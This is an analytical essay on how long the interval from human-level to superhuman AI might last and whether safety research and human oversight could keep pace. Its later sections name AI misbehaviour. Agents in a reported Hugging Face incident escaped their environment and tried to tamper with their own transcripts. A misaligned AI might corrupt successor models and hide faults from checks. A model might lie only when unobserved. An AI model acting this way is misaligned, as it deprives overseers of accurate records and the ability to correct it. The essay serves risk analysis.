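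A shortage of data may limit what AI becomes good at without stopping automated AI research. Ord suggests that even with unlimited compute, a system trained by current methods might stop improving in fields where no algorithm can judge the quality of its work. Progress would then accelerate only in some fields, which could still be dangerous.

### Tasks that still need people

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with each step waiting for the one before, and people have to do five of those hours themselves. If AI does the other 95 hours' work ten times as fast, the project takes 14.5 hours, so it runs about seven times as fast as before. If AI is 100 times as fast, the project takes just under six hours and runs about 17 times as fast. Even if AI takes no time at all, the five human hours remain, so the project can never run more than 20 times as fast:

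maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that keeps its old speed

If a twentyfold speedup lasted, each year would still bring two decades of progress at the old pace. But it probably would not last if the human share stayed at 5%, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort had stopped growing.

The limit rises as AI takes over more of the remaining work. If the human share falls from 5% to 2.5%, the maximum rises from 20 to 40, and at 1% it is 100. Tadepalli derives a more general ceiling for research in which many tasks go on at once:

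maximum research capacity = (1 ÷ human share of tasks)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) measures how far more work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. If it cannot do so at all, σ is 0 and a human share of 5% again gives a ceiling of 20. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the same share gives a ceiling of about 2,200, though a company would need practically unlimited AI labour to get close to it. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on σ as well as on the human share. The value of 0.61 comes from a model of AI automation across the whole economy, so it may not suit AI research.

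In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) examined the claim that automating AI research would by itself be enough to cause explosive growth, because the automated researchers would then solve the problems that still prevented full automation elsewhere. Their 2026 paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, models research fields as a network in which progress in one field helps the others. According to Chan and colleagues, it finds that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause explosive growth even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

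Software and chip research can sustain an acceleration together even if neither could alone. As a simplified example, suppose that when software gets 10% better, software research produces 7% more improvement per year. Percentage growth then slows, because maintaining it from a base that is 10% larger requires 10% more improvement. Now suppose that a 10% improvement in chips adds another 4%. When software and chips both get 10% better, software research produces about 11% more improvement per year, and software growth speeds up. If chip research benefits in the same way, both fields can keep accelerating.

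Cunningham and colleagues' general test puts all these effects into a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. In the example it is 1.1.

This result makes an explosion easier to reach but not necessarily quick. The hardware loop could take years, so an interval of a few months would have to come mostly from software improvements. Researchers also have no data on which AI research tasks will be hardest to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

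### Training runs and work that must happen in order

Large training runs can take three months or more. Suppose a company needs a year to produce each new model, with nine months for research and three for training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, each new model takes 3.9 months, so the company produces models about three times as fast. Even if the research took no time, each model would still take three months to train.

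Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model through further training or better tools, without starting again, or by using more efficient software to shorten training. In the worked example with r at about 1.4, nine doublings made software 512 times as good. If all of that gain were in training efficiency, a company could cut a 90-day run to nine days and still have about 51 times as much effective compute as before. Forethought concludes that long training runs would slow progress but that such workarounds might still allow an explosion. Chan and colleagues agree that workarounds exist but find it unclear how much they can help.

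Experiments can cause similar delays. A project that needs ten three-day experiments, each designed from the results of the last, takes at least 30 days. A million AI researchers could explore many other projects in the meantime, but they could not finish this one sooner. Running fewer copies at higher speed would shorten the thinking between experiments but not the experiments themselves.

The growth equation leaves out the limits on dividing up research that Phil Trammell describes. With a λ of 0.7, it predicts that a million times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. The omission is a reason to distrust such predictions.

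### Generation time and growth to infinity

The growth equation also assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, improvements arrive in rounds, as when a company finishes a new model and puts it to work on its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and he proves that growth to infinity by a finite date depends on it. Two conditions must both hold:

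- The generation times of an endless series of rounds must add up to a finite total.
- Capability must eventually pass every finite level as the rounds continue.

The first condition is hard to meet. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an endless series takes two years in all, so the condition holds. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the time per round still shrinks towards zero, but too slowly to meet the condition. A thousand rounds take about 7.5 years, a million take about 14.4, and the total keeps rising without limit.

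If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time. With a minimum of one day, for example, at most 365 rounds fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so the year's total is finite however large the improvements become. But if the rounds shorten quickly enough, adding the same amount in each one would be enough to reach infinity in a finite time.

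Capability can still grow faster than exponentially if each generation of AI takes the same time to develop. The table compares two companies that each take three months per generation. One doubles its AI's capability with every generation. The other doubles it in the first, then multiplies it by 4, 8 and 16 in the next three, because each system is better at finding improvements than the last.

| Time | Same gain every round | Gain grows every round |
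|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 3 months | 2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 4 | 8 |
| 9 months | 8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 16 | 1,024 |

Each of the second company's rounds takes three months, but the last contains four doublings, so capability is by then doubling about every three weeks. The theorem rules out infinity in this case but not a dangerous jump, and Ord warns that a steady tenfold speed-up could also be dangerous.

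Ord thinks generation times would probably fall for a while and then reach a minimum. In the shortest loops, an agent might redesign the software tools around it within seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements unless the underlying model also got better. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new method of making chips can take decades. Ord therefore thinks growth could plausibly accelerate as AI replaced slower human work, continue for some time at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off. The final level might depend on the limits of chip design, neural networks or the supply of training data, some of which AI could reach well before the limits of intelligence itself.

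## How long the interval might last

The length of the interval depends on how far apart human-level and superhuman AI are, and on how fast AI gets from one to the other:

length of the interval = distance ÷ average speed-up factor

The length of the interval is the distance from human-level AI to far more powerful AI, divided by a speed-up factor. The distance is the number of years the progress would take at a stated earlier pace, and the speed-up factor is how many times faster than that pace progress is during the interval. If the distance is four years at the pace of the early 2020s, the interval lasts four years with no speed-up, 16 months at three times that pace and about five months at ten times.

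| Distance at the earlier pace | No speed-up | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 8 months | 2.4 months |
| 4 years | 4 years | 16 months | 4.8 months |
| 8 years | 8 years | 32 months | 9.6 months |

Uncertainty about the distance between human-level and superhuman AI matters as much as uncertainty about the speed of progress, because doubling the distance lengthens the interval as much as halving the speed. Companies can measure how fast their models are improving now, but they can't measure the distance to superhuman AI because nobody has built it.

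The average speed-up is easy to overestimate when progress accelerates. Suppose AI makes the first two years' worth of progress at twice the earlier pace and the next two years' worth at ten times that pace. The first half takes a year and the second takes 2.4 months, so the total is about 14 months. The average speed-up is about 3.3, well below 6, the midpoint of two and ten, because most of the time is spent at the slower pace.

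### A simulation with a fixed stock of chips

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company fully automates its AI research. They start with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900. They assume that from then on the company gets no more chips, so only its software improves, and that nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe. They also assume that software and compute each contributed half of recent progress, so software has to advance twice as fast as before to keep overall progress at its old pace.

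The results depend mostly on three guesses. One is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software progress becomes when the automated researchers start work. Five AI researchers gave survey answers that implied a factor of 10 or 28, depending on how the interviewers put the question. A simple economic model gave 15. In that model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they partly duplicate each other's work, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI would already have found many of the easier improvements.

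The returns to research effort, r, are also a guess. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They raise it to about 4 to allow for gains in capability and for training after the main run, then lower it in three steps to 1.2, mainly because hardware is fixed and ideas get harder to find. Each of these five adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 40% chance that progress slows from the start.

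The last is how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. A person's learning over a lifetime takes roughly 10^24 operations, by one estimate, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. Training that matched human efficiency would then be 10,000 times as efficient. They think AI could become much more efficient than that, since a brain sees very little data for its size and much of that data has nothing to do with AI research. Altogether they allow for improvements by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit.

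The simulation then adds up the time each doubling of software takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much extra labour speeds up research, with a median of 0.3. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months, where a doubling is any gain that helps research as much as having twice as many copies. At eight times that pace, the first doubling takes about 11 days. If r is 1.2, the next takes about 97% as long. The pace therefore changes little at first, and the company makes roughly eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of progress overall.

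Across all the simulations, the chance of more than three years of overall progress happening in one year is about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time is about 20%. The chance of three years of progress happening within four months is about 40%, and the chance of ten years is about 10%.

The one-year results depend heavily on the guess about the initial speed-up. Making three years of overall progress in one year requires software to advance at six times its earlier pace, and making ten years of progress requires twenty times. Davidson and Houlden treat each doubling between 2 and 32 as equally likely, which gives about a 60% chance that the initial speed-up exceeds six and about a 17% chance that it exceeds twenty. These chances are almost the same as the model's final results because, over a year, the simulations in which feedback speeds up research roughly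 cancel those in which it fades. Feedback matters more in extreme cases, such as ten years of progress in four months. That requires software to advance 60 times as fast as before, nearly double the highest initial speed-up, so it happens only in simulations where research accelerates.

Davidson and Houlden illustrate three years of progress by noting that OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and another three to reach its reasoning model o3. They also quote Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that six years' worth of progress might take a company from 30,000 expert-level systems thinking at 30 times human speed to 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each of the 30 million would surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a typical one. AI Futures Project requires a margin of only twice that gap for superintelligence. If the margin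 grew evenly, AI would reach that level after about four years' worth of progress, which takes about a year in the median case. These estimates are untested, and Davidson and Houlden say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

Some of their assumptions probably make progress look too slow. For example, a real company would keep buying chips. Other assumptions may make progress look too fast, such as setting the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, which removes any limit that scarce chips might put on progress. If software could never advance more than six times as fast as before, one of the lower limits Davidson has considered, AI could make at most three years of overall progress in one year.

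### Other forecasts and where they start

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy also divided distance by speed, to estimate how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of the economy's intellectual tasks to automating all of them. The best guess for the distance was a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, with a plausible range from tenfold to 100-million-fold. Human investment alone would cover that distance in about eight years by a simple calculation, or twelve by a more careful one. Help from partly automated research cut the twelve years to five, and allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs lowered the median to about three.

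Davidson gave less attention to the period after AGI. The estimate of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence rested mainly on AGI multiplying software research effort more than tenfold and on algorithmic efficiency already doubling about once a year. Davidson was also uncertain about the length of the earlier period, giving a 10% chance that it would last less than about four months and a 10% chance that it would last more than 20 years.

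The scenario *AI 2027* is based on a forecast that defines the distance between milestones differently. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) first estimated how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, with a fixed number of researchers and no growth in training compute. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work. The dates below assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Such a coder beats the best human programmers at AI research tasks but may lack a scientist's judgement.

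| Next milestone | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI, start to end of the step | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher as good as the best human, but faster | 4 years (15% chance of no time at all) | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
| AI researcher vastly better than the best human | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence at every intellectual task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

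At 25 times human speed, 19 years of work takes about nine months, and at 250 times it takes less than one month. The simulation raises the speed-up gradually, so the median dates are about four months apart. The median dates for the best-human AI researcher and superintelligence are nine months apart. People alone would need 114 years to cover that distance, so the average speed-up is about 150. This figure can't be combined with the four-year distance used earlier, because that distance assumes the AI industry's pace in the early 2020s, and a fixed group of people running out of ideas would progress far more slowly.

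Kokotajlo and Lifland's headline forecast is about one year from superhuman coder to superintelligence, but they were very unsure how much work this would take. Their 80% range for the final step is 2.4 to one million years of human work, so their 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

Eight months later, their group, the AI Futures Project, replaced this forecast with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which gives more weight to research taste, the skill of choosing directions and learning from experiments. It estimates how fast this skill will improve by using data on how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability at other tasks. With median inputs, improvements in taste alone are too weak to sustain acceleration, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. The new model therefore predicts a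 slower takeoff, but it gives a 38% chance of one at least as fast as the median in *AI 2027*.

Lifland's own forecast was somewhat faster than the model's. He gave a 30% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of under three years. One reason was that AI might also automate chip production and much of the economy, which the model leaves out. Another was that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

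The arrival dates in such models can be very sensitive to their inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing only the input that governs how quickly time horizons lengthen could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Forecasts of the interval rest even more on judgement, because the time horizon gives little direct evidence about what happens after full automation.

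Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added the time needed to train each new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also allowed a 25% chance that unknown steps, which have to happen in sequence, would make it take more than six months to get from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Davidson and Houlden had tried a simpler correction for training time, in which the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, and it changed their results by no more than about two percentage points. The August forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the interval longer than forecast.

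After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, Cotra offered a more alarming extrapolation, in which superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that researchers will keep speeding up as AI improves, but calls the extrapolation naive.

A made-up example shows how much depends on compounding. Suppose superintelligence is four years of progress away from today's AI at the old pace, and AI now progresses twice as fast. If the pace stays constant, getting there takes two years. If it doubles after each year's worth of progress, the four steps take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, or about 11 months. Cotra counts from the AI of November 2026, so the interval after human-level AI would be only the last part of that year. In the example, if human-level AI arrived after two of the four steps,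 the rest would take about ten weeks.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about the same evidence, treating it as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. An explosion driven by software alone requires the loop to strengthen while compute stays fixed, and Anthropic's compute has not stayed fixed.

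| Forecast | From | To | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Less than 1 year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Best-human AI researcher, but faster | Superintelligence | About 9 months between median dates |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Full automation with fixed chips | More than 3 years of further progress | About 60% chance within 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 (Lifland's view) | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
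| Cotra, November 2026 | AI of November 2026 | Superintelligence | Less than 1 year if acceleration compounds |

These forecasters broadly agree on a year or so, but they know each other's work well. Greenblatt and Lifland reviewed Davidson and Houlden's paper, and Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were strangers. Paul Christiano's change of mind deserves more weight. He had argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would probably be slow, but now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*. This warning doesn't indicate how likely he thinks that is.

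### Doubts about a short interval

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) sought views from a wider group. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven came from a search of published papers on the subject, eight from conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants, whom the interviewers had asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

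Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but participants in 16 of the interviews raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants cited limits on compute and five cited limits on data. Others doubted that AI could produce research ideas good enough to change the field, or tell them apart from bad ones. A researcher at a leading AI company disagreed that self-improvement would start on the day somebody got it working, and thought the change would be "much more gradual".

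Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Each group had reasons to distrust the other's judgement. Company staff had seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, but people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join such companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics described an academic culture that rewards criticism, where someone who talks about an intelligence explosion may look like a crackpot.

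The interviews give no estimate of how long the interval would last, and 25 people who accepted an invitation cannot represent the whole field. Some of the recruiting went through contacts from an AI safety training programme, which may have brought in people more worried than average. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so some participants may have changed their minds since. But the study shows that a researcher can accept recursive improvement and still doubt that it would be explosive.

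In July 2025, CSET held a closed-door workshop where people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed the same disagreement for a day and a half. The report by Toner and colleagues lists 14 authors and thanks six other participants, but doesn't give total attendance. Those named include both Greenblatt and Sayash Kapoor, who disagree sharply about where AI is heading. The organisers chose whom to invite, so the workshop, like the interviews, was not a poll.

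Toner and colleagues describe four patterns behind the participants' views. In an "explosion", AI's boost to research productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. In a "fizzle", AI takes over more of the research, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next. Under "Amdahl's law", a computer science rule about the slowest part of a system, some essential tasks are hard to automate and hold back everything else. In an "expanding pie", people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people stay central even if progress is rapid.

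A fizzle lengthens the interval, perhaps indefinitely, because AI reaches human level and then improves slowly. Under Amdahl's law or with an expanding pie, people still do some of the research, so AI does not reach human level as defined here. Anyone who expects either of the last two patterns doubts that the interval will begin soon, but might still expect it to be short if it did begin.

New evidence may not settle in advance the argument over how fast AI will progress. At the time of the workshop, AI was poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame clumsy software that engineers would soon fix. Likewise, rapid automation of coding could lead to automation of everything else, or it could bring companies sooner to tasks that are hard to specify and check.

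Participants also disagreed about whether skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. If it did not, superhuman AI would arrive later than the research figures suggest. Toner and colleagues think such a lag could give governments time to respond.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that faster progress on work a computer can check does not necessarily mean that AI is gaining the other skills it would need to improve itself. Salvaggio also warns that AI agents with the same training tend to settle on similar ideas. If they learned only from each other, they could amplify those ideas without improving them, like feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker.

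The comparison fits some parts of AI research better than others. An agent that trains a model and measures its score gains information it did not have before, so the loop is not closed as it is between a microphone and speaker. But someone has to choose which hypotheses to test, and if a million copies all favour the same few, adding copies or speed will not make up for the missing ones. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Salvaggio cites, agents failed to recognise when an approach had stopped working and they should start again.

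Someone can expect human-level AI to arrive early without expecting the interval to last only a few months. Salvaggio quotes Patel, for example, as expecting AI to match the best humans at AI research very soon, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. These two milestones could be up to about three years apart, and AI would still only match the experts when it reached the second.

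### When the acceleration starts early

The company researcher's remark about gradual change points to a common argument against a sudden jump, which is that AI will speed up research well before it can do all of it. Progress will already be fast when full automation arrives, and weaker AI will have found many of the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden note that if fully automated research is 30 times as fast as human research, slightly weaker systems may already have made research 10 times as fast, so the last step would only triple the pace.

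This makes the change less sudden, but it also brings human-level AI closer. Suppose that at the old pace, human-level AI would take four years and superhuman AI four more.

- If AI gives no help until it can do everything, and then makes progress ten times as fast, human-level AI arrives in four years and superhuman AI about five months later.
- If partial automation doubles the average pace before human-level AI, and the loss of easy improvements cuts the later speed-up to eight, human-level AI arrives in two years and superhuman AI six months after that.

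The interval is about a month longer in the gradual case, but the total time until superhuman AI falls from about 53 months to 30. Anyone who planned to prepare before human-level AI arrived would have about two years less to do so, and only one extra month afterwards. In Davidson's 2023 model, partial automation similarly cut the crossing from twelve years to five.

Davidson and Houlden also ran a version of their simulation in which AI's help grows over five years, from a 10% boost to its full strength. In this version, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one was 32%, up from 17%. The gradual start may not be the cause, because they also used a higher r, with a median of 1.7, and put the physical limits further away to account for starting with earlier, less efficient software. The simulation therefore does not support the idea that a gradual start prevents an explosion, but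 it cannot show that a gradual start makes one more likely either.

A gradual acceleration could still serve as a warning if people outside the companies can see it and recognise what it means, but they may find it difficult to see. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that speeds up AI research in-house. METR gained access inside Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

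It is also hard to recognise, even for people who follow the subject full time. In December 2025, AI Futures Project moved its median date for automated coding three to five years later. About two years of that change came from lowering its estimate of how much partial automation speeds up research. The group soon began moving its dates earlier again, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research about as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later, and they called the size of the effect very unexpected.

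## Whether safety work and human oversight could keep pace

A short interval would do little harm if the work that protects people sped up as much as the work that creates the danger. Suppose superhuman AI is four years beyond human-level AI at the earlier pace, and making it safe also takes four years of research. If AI makes both kinds of work ten times as fast, a company finishes both in about five months. If safety research speeds up less than that, the stronger AI arrives first. The amount of safety work that fits into the interval, in years at the earlier pace, is:

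safety work done = distance × (speed-up of safety work ÷ speed-up of AI progress)

| Speed-up of AI progress | Speed-up of safety work | Length of the interval | Safety work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.8 months | 4 years |
| 10 | 3 | 4.8 months | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 1 | 4.8 months | 0.4 years |
| 2 | 2 | 24 months | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 | 24 months | 2 years |

A five-month interval in which safety work keeps up with AI capabilities is better than a two-year one in which it falls behind. If safety research needed six years instead of four, speeding it up as much as capabilities research would not be enough. Slowing the pace would not solve that problem either, unless safety work progressed faster relative to capabilities.

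Ord argues that self-improving AI would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as technical safety research, deliberation inside the AI company, and society's efforts to understand and respond. AISI similarly warns that AI progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards.

### What AI can speed up and what takes calendar time

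AI speeds up safety work most where a computer can score the result. An agent can repair a security flaw and rerun the tests in minutes. It can write a proof that a program keeps two users' files apart, and a proof checker can verify it. It can try hundreds of training methods to see which makes a model least likely to break its rules.

Research on capabilities has the same advantage, usually to a greater degree. Engineers can tell within hours whether a change made some training code faster. A safety score is harder to interpret, because a model that never lies and a model that lies only when it won't be caught get the same score on a test for lying. Proofs are similarly limited because they cover only the property that somebody wrote down, and nobody knows how to write "acts in people's interests" in a form that a proof checker accepts.

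How long it takes to find a fault by watching a system in use depends on the fault. If an agent completes 3,000 realistic tasks without a serious accident, researchers can be about 95% confident that its rate of serious accidents is below 1 in 1,000 tasks. A company with many copies of the agent could run those tasks in an afternoon. It couldn't so quickly find a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for one client for six months, or after criminals have had time to learn how to exploit it.

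Deliberation also takes time, because members of a board or parliament have to read the evidence, argue and sometimes change their minds. AI could help with this too. Chan and colleagues cite work by Tessler and others on AI that helps people find common ground in democratic debate, and suggest, more speculatively, that AI could speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster. Help in finding common ground might shorten a negotiation, but it seems unlikely to make one ten times faster while people still have to make up their own minds.

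Even a small amount of slow work limits how much AI can speed up a safety project. If a fifth of the work has to stay at its old speed, and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the whole project runs only about 3.6 times as fast. If AI progress ran at ten times its earlier pace, safety researchers would complete about 1.4 years' worth of work in the time AI made four years' worth of progress. Capability research also has slow steps, such as long training runs, but safety work probably has more, since it includes most of the watching and deliberating.

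### Software repairs and vaccines

Cybersecurity is one of the easier cases, since a defender's AI can write a patch and distribute it online as fast as an attacker's AI can work. Chan and colleagues add that organisations could still slow defenders down. A hospital, for example, might have to test the patch on old equipment and wait for a quiet night to install it, delays that an attacker doesn't face.

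The gap is wider for vaccines. Suppose that without AI an attacker needs 12 months to design a virus and one month to grow it, while defenders need 12 months to design a vaccine and six months to manufacture and distribute it. AI then cuts both design times to one week.

| | Without AI | With AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 13 months | about 5 weeks | more than 10 times |
| Defenders | 18 months | just over 6 months | about 3 times |

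AI helped both sides equally with design, but the attacker had much less physical work left to do, and the virus spreads on its own after release.

A vaccine usually has to be developed after the virus it protects against, but stockpiled masks and better air filters would work against many viruses that nobody has designed yet. If governments built these defences before the interval began, it would no longer matter that they are slow to build. Chan and colleagues also allow that AI could make the world more stable in fields where defenders have the natural advantage.

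### What an eleven-week assessment would cover

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, as Lorica notes. METR estimated that the pace of research had doubled, and at that pace 11 weeks would bring about five months of progress. At ten times the earlier pace, they would bring just over two years of progress. By the end of the assessment, staff would be using models two years more advanced than the ones the assessors first asked about.

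Outside reviews also reach the public some time after the models they concern. On 5 November 2026, METR published its review of a risk report about the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them had been low. If progress were ten times faster, 16 weeks would bring about three years of progress at the earlier pace. The company would then be using much stronger models by the time the public learned that the risk from the July models had been low.

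Assessors can use AI too. Suppose AI makes data analysis and writing, which take eight of the 11 weeks, ten times as fast. The other three weeks, spent on work such as interviewing people and agreeing with the company on what to publish, stay the same. The assessment then takes 3.8 weeks, in which the company makes 38 weeks of progress. That is much better than 110, but still more than three times the progress the company would have made during an 11-week assessment at its earlier pace.

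The first version of a safety argument may also be wrong. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were not detailed enough, and its earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI had automated all of it.

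METR's criticism concerned what an early warning needs to detect. Anthropic published another risk report in August, about six months after the first. An interval of 4.8 months would end before a company completed one such round of report, criticism and new report.

### Bigger jumps between models

Ord's second concern is that each new model could be a much larger step up from the last, leaving society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. A company that releases a model every four months would release about 12 during four years of progress at the earlier pace. Each would be only a little stronger than the one before, and users would find many of its faults before the next came out. If progress were ten times faster, the same gains would take 4.8 months, and the company would release only one model in that time.

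The company could keep the steps small by releasing a model every 12 days, but then people would have only 12 days to learn from each one before the next one came out. Researchers could keep studying older models, so Ord may go too far in saying that the opportunity would disappear altogether. But what they learned would often come too late to affect the next model.

The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how long it takes to learn such lessons. OpenAI disclosed it in July 2026, and outside investigators published an account of the agents' behaviour in August. That is quick by most standards, but if AI progress became ten times faster, a one-month delay would cover ten months of progress at the earlier pace.

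Ord adds that the leader's growing advantage would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Companies that expect that outcome have less reason to stop and study a model that seems to work.

### Faults that pass to the next model

An AI system that does most of the research may influence its successor by choosing the training data, building the practice environments, grading the answers and recommending which version to keep. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could use this position to corrupt every system that came after it. An AI can also pass on faults unintentionally. If it gives high grades to answers that only look right, the next model learns to produce such answers, and may then grade the model after that.

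The danger grows with the number of model generations. If each new model had a 5% chance of acquiring a serious undetected fault, the chance of at least one in ten generations would be about 40%. If people had enough time between generations to catch half of these faults, the chance would fall to about 22%. These figures are invented and treat each generation as independent, which is optimistic if a faulty model tries to hide its fault from later checks.

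A company that found a fault in its model could return to a version saved before the fault appeared. But if progress were ten times as fast as before, going back two months would give up as much progress as 20 months used to bring. Managers worried about falling behind a competitor might prefer to repair the current model and hope they had found every problem.

The Hugging Face incident is only indirect evidence for this risk. Chan and colleagues use it to illustrate agents escaping their intended environment rather than corrupting a successor. The agents' attempt to tamper with their own transcripts is more relevant, because people would need accurate records to trace a fault from one model to the next.

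### When people stop doing the research

People who leave AI research to machines would lose the opportunity to find problems even before they lost the expertise to do so. A researcher who runs an experiment by hand might notice an odd result along the way, but one who receives only the conclusion would not see it.

Expertise fades more slowly, since someone who has not repaired a training run for six months probably still remembers how. In a short interval, the larger problem would be that this knowledge goes out of date. If research moved at ten times the earlier pace, six months would bring five years' worth of new methods, and even the best human experts would be trying to check work that used techniques they had never learned. Gradual loss of skill matters more in the years before human-level AI, when companies may train fewer newcomers because agents do the work beginners used to practise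 on.

Oversight also becomes harder as the amount of work to check grows. If a team reads one code change in ten and AI then produces ten times as many changes, the same team can read only one in 100. It could read summaries instead, but a one-page summary of ten times as much work has to leave out more, and another AI will probably have written it. Several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are also weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

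### AI that does safety research

The best reason to think safety work could keep up is that AI can do it. Human-level AI can by definition do every task in AI research, and much technical safety research involves the same tasks. A company able to run 20 million AI researchers could assign 5% of them, or one million, to safety. These systems could work on making their successors safe before anyone built a superhuman one. On this view, human-level AI would be the best tool safety researchers have ever had, and they should want to use it as soon as they can trust it.

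The best-known evidence for this comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI smarter than themselves.

In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The weak model had about half a billion parameters and the strong one about four billion. Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered:

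gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

For example, if the weak model were right 60% of the time and a strong model trained on correct answers were right 80% of the time, a method that reached 70% would score 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time that cost about $18,000 in total, or $22 an hour.

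The comparison somewhat favours the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week work about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adjusting known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. Still, nearly closing the gap for $18,000 is impressive, and a company could repeat the exercise on many problems at once.

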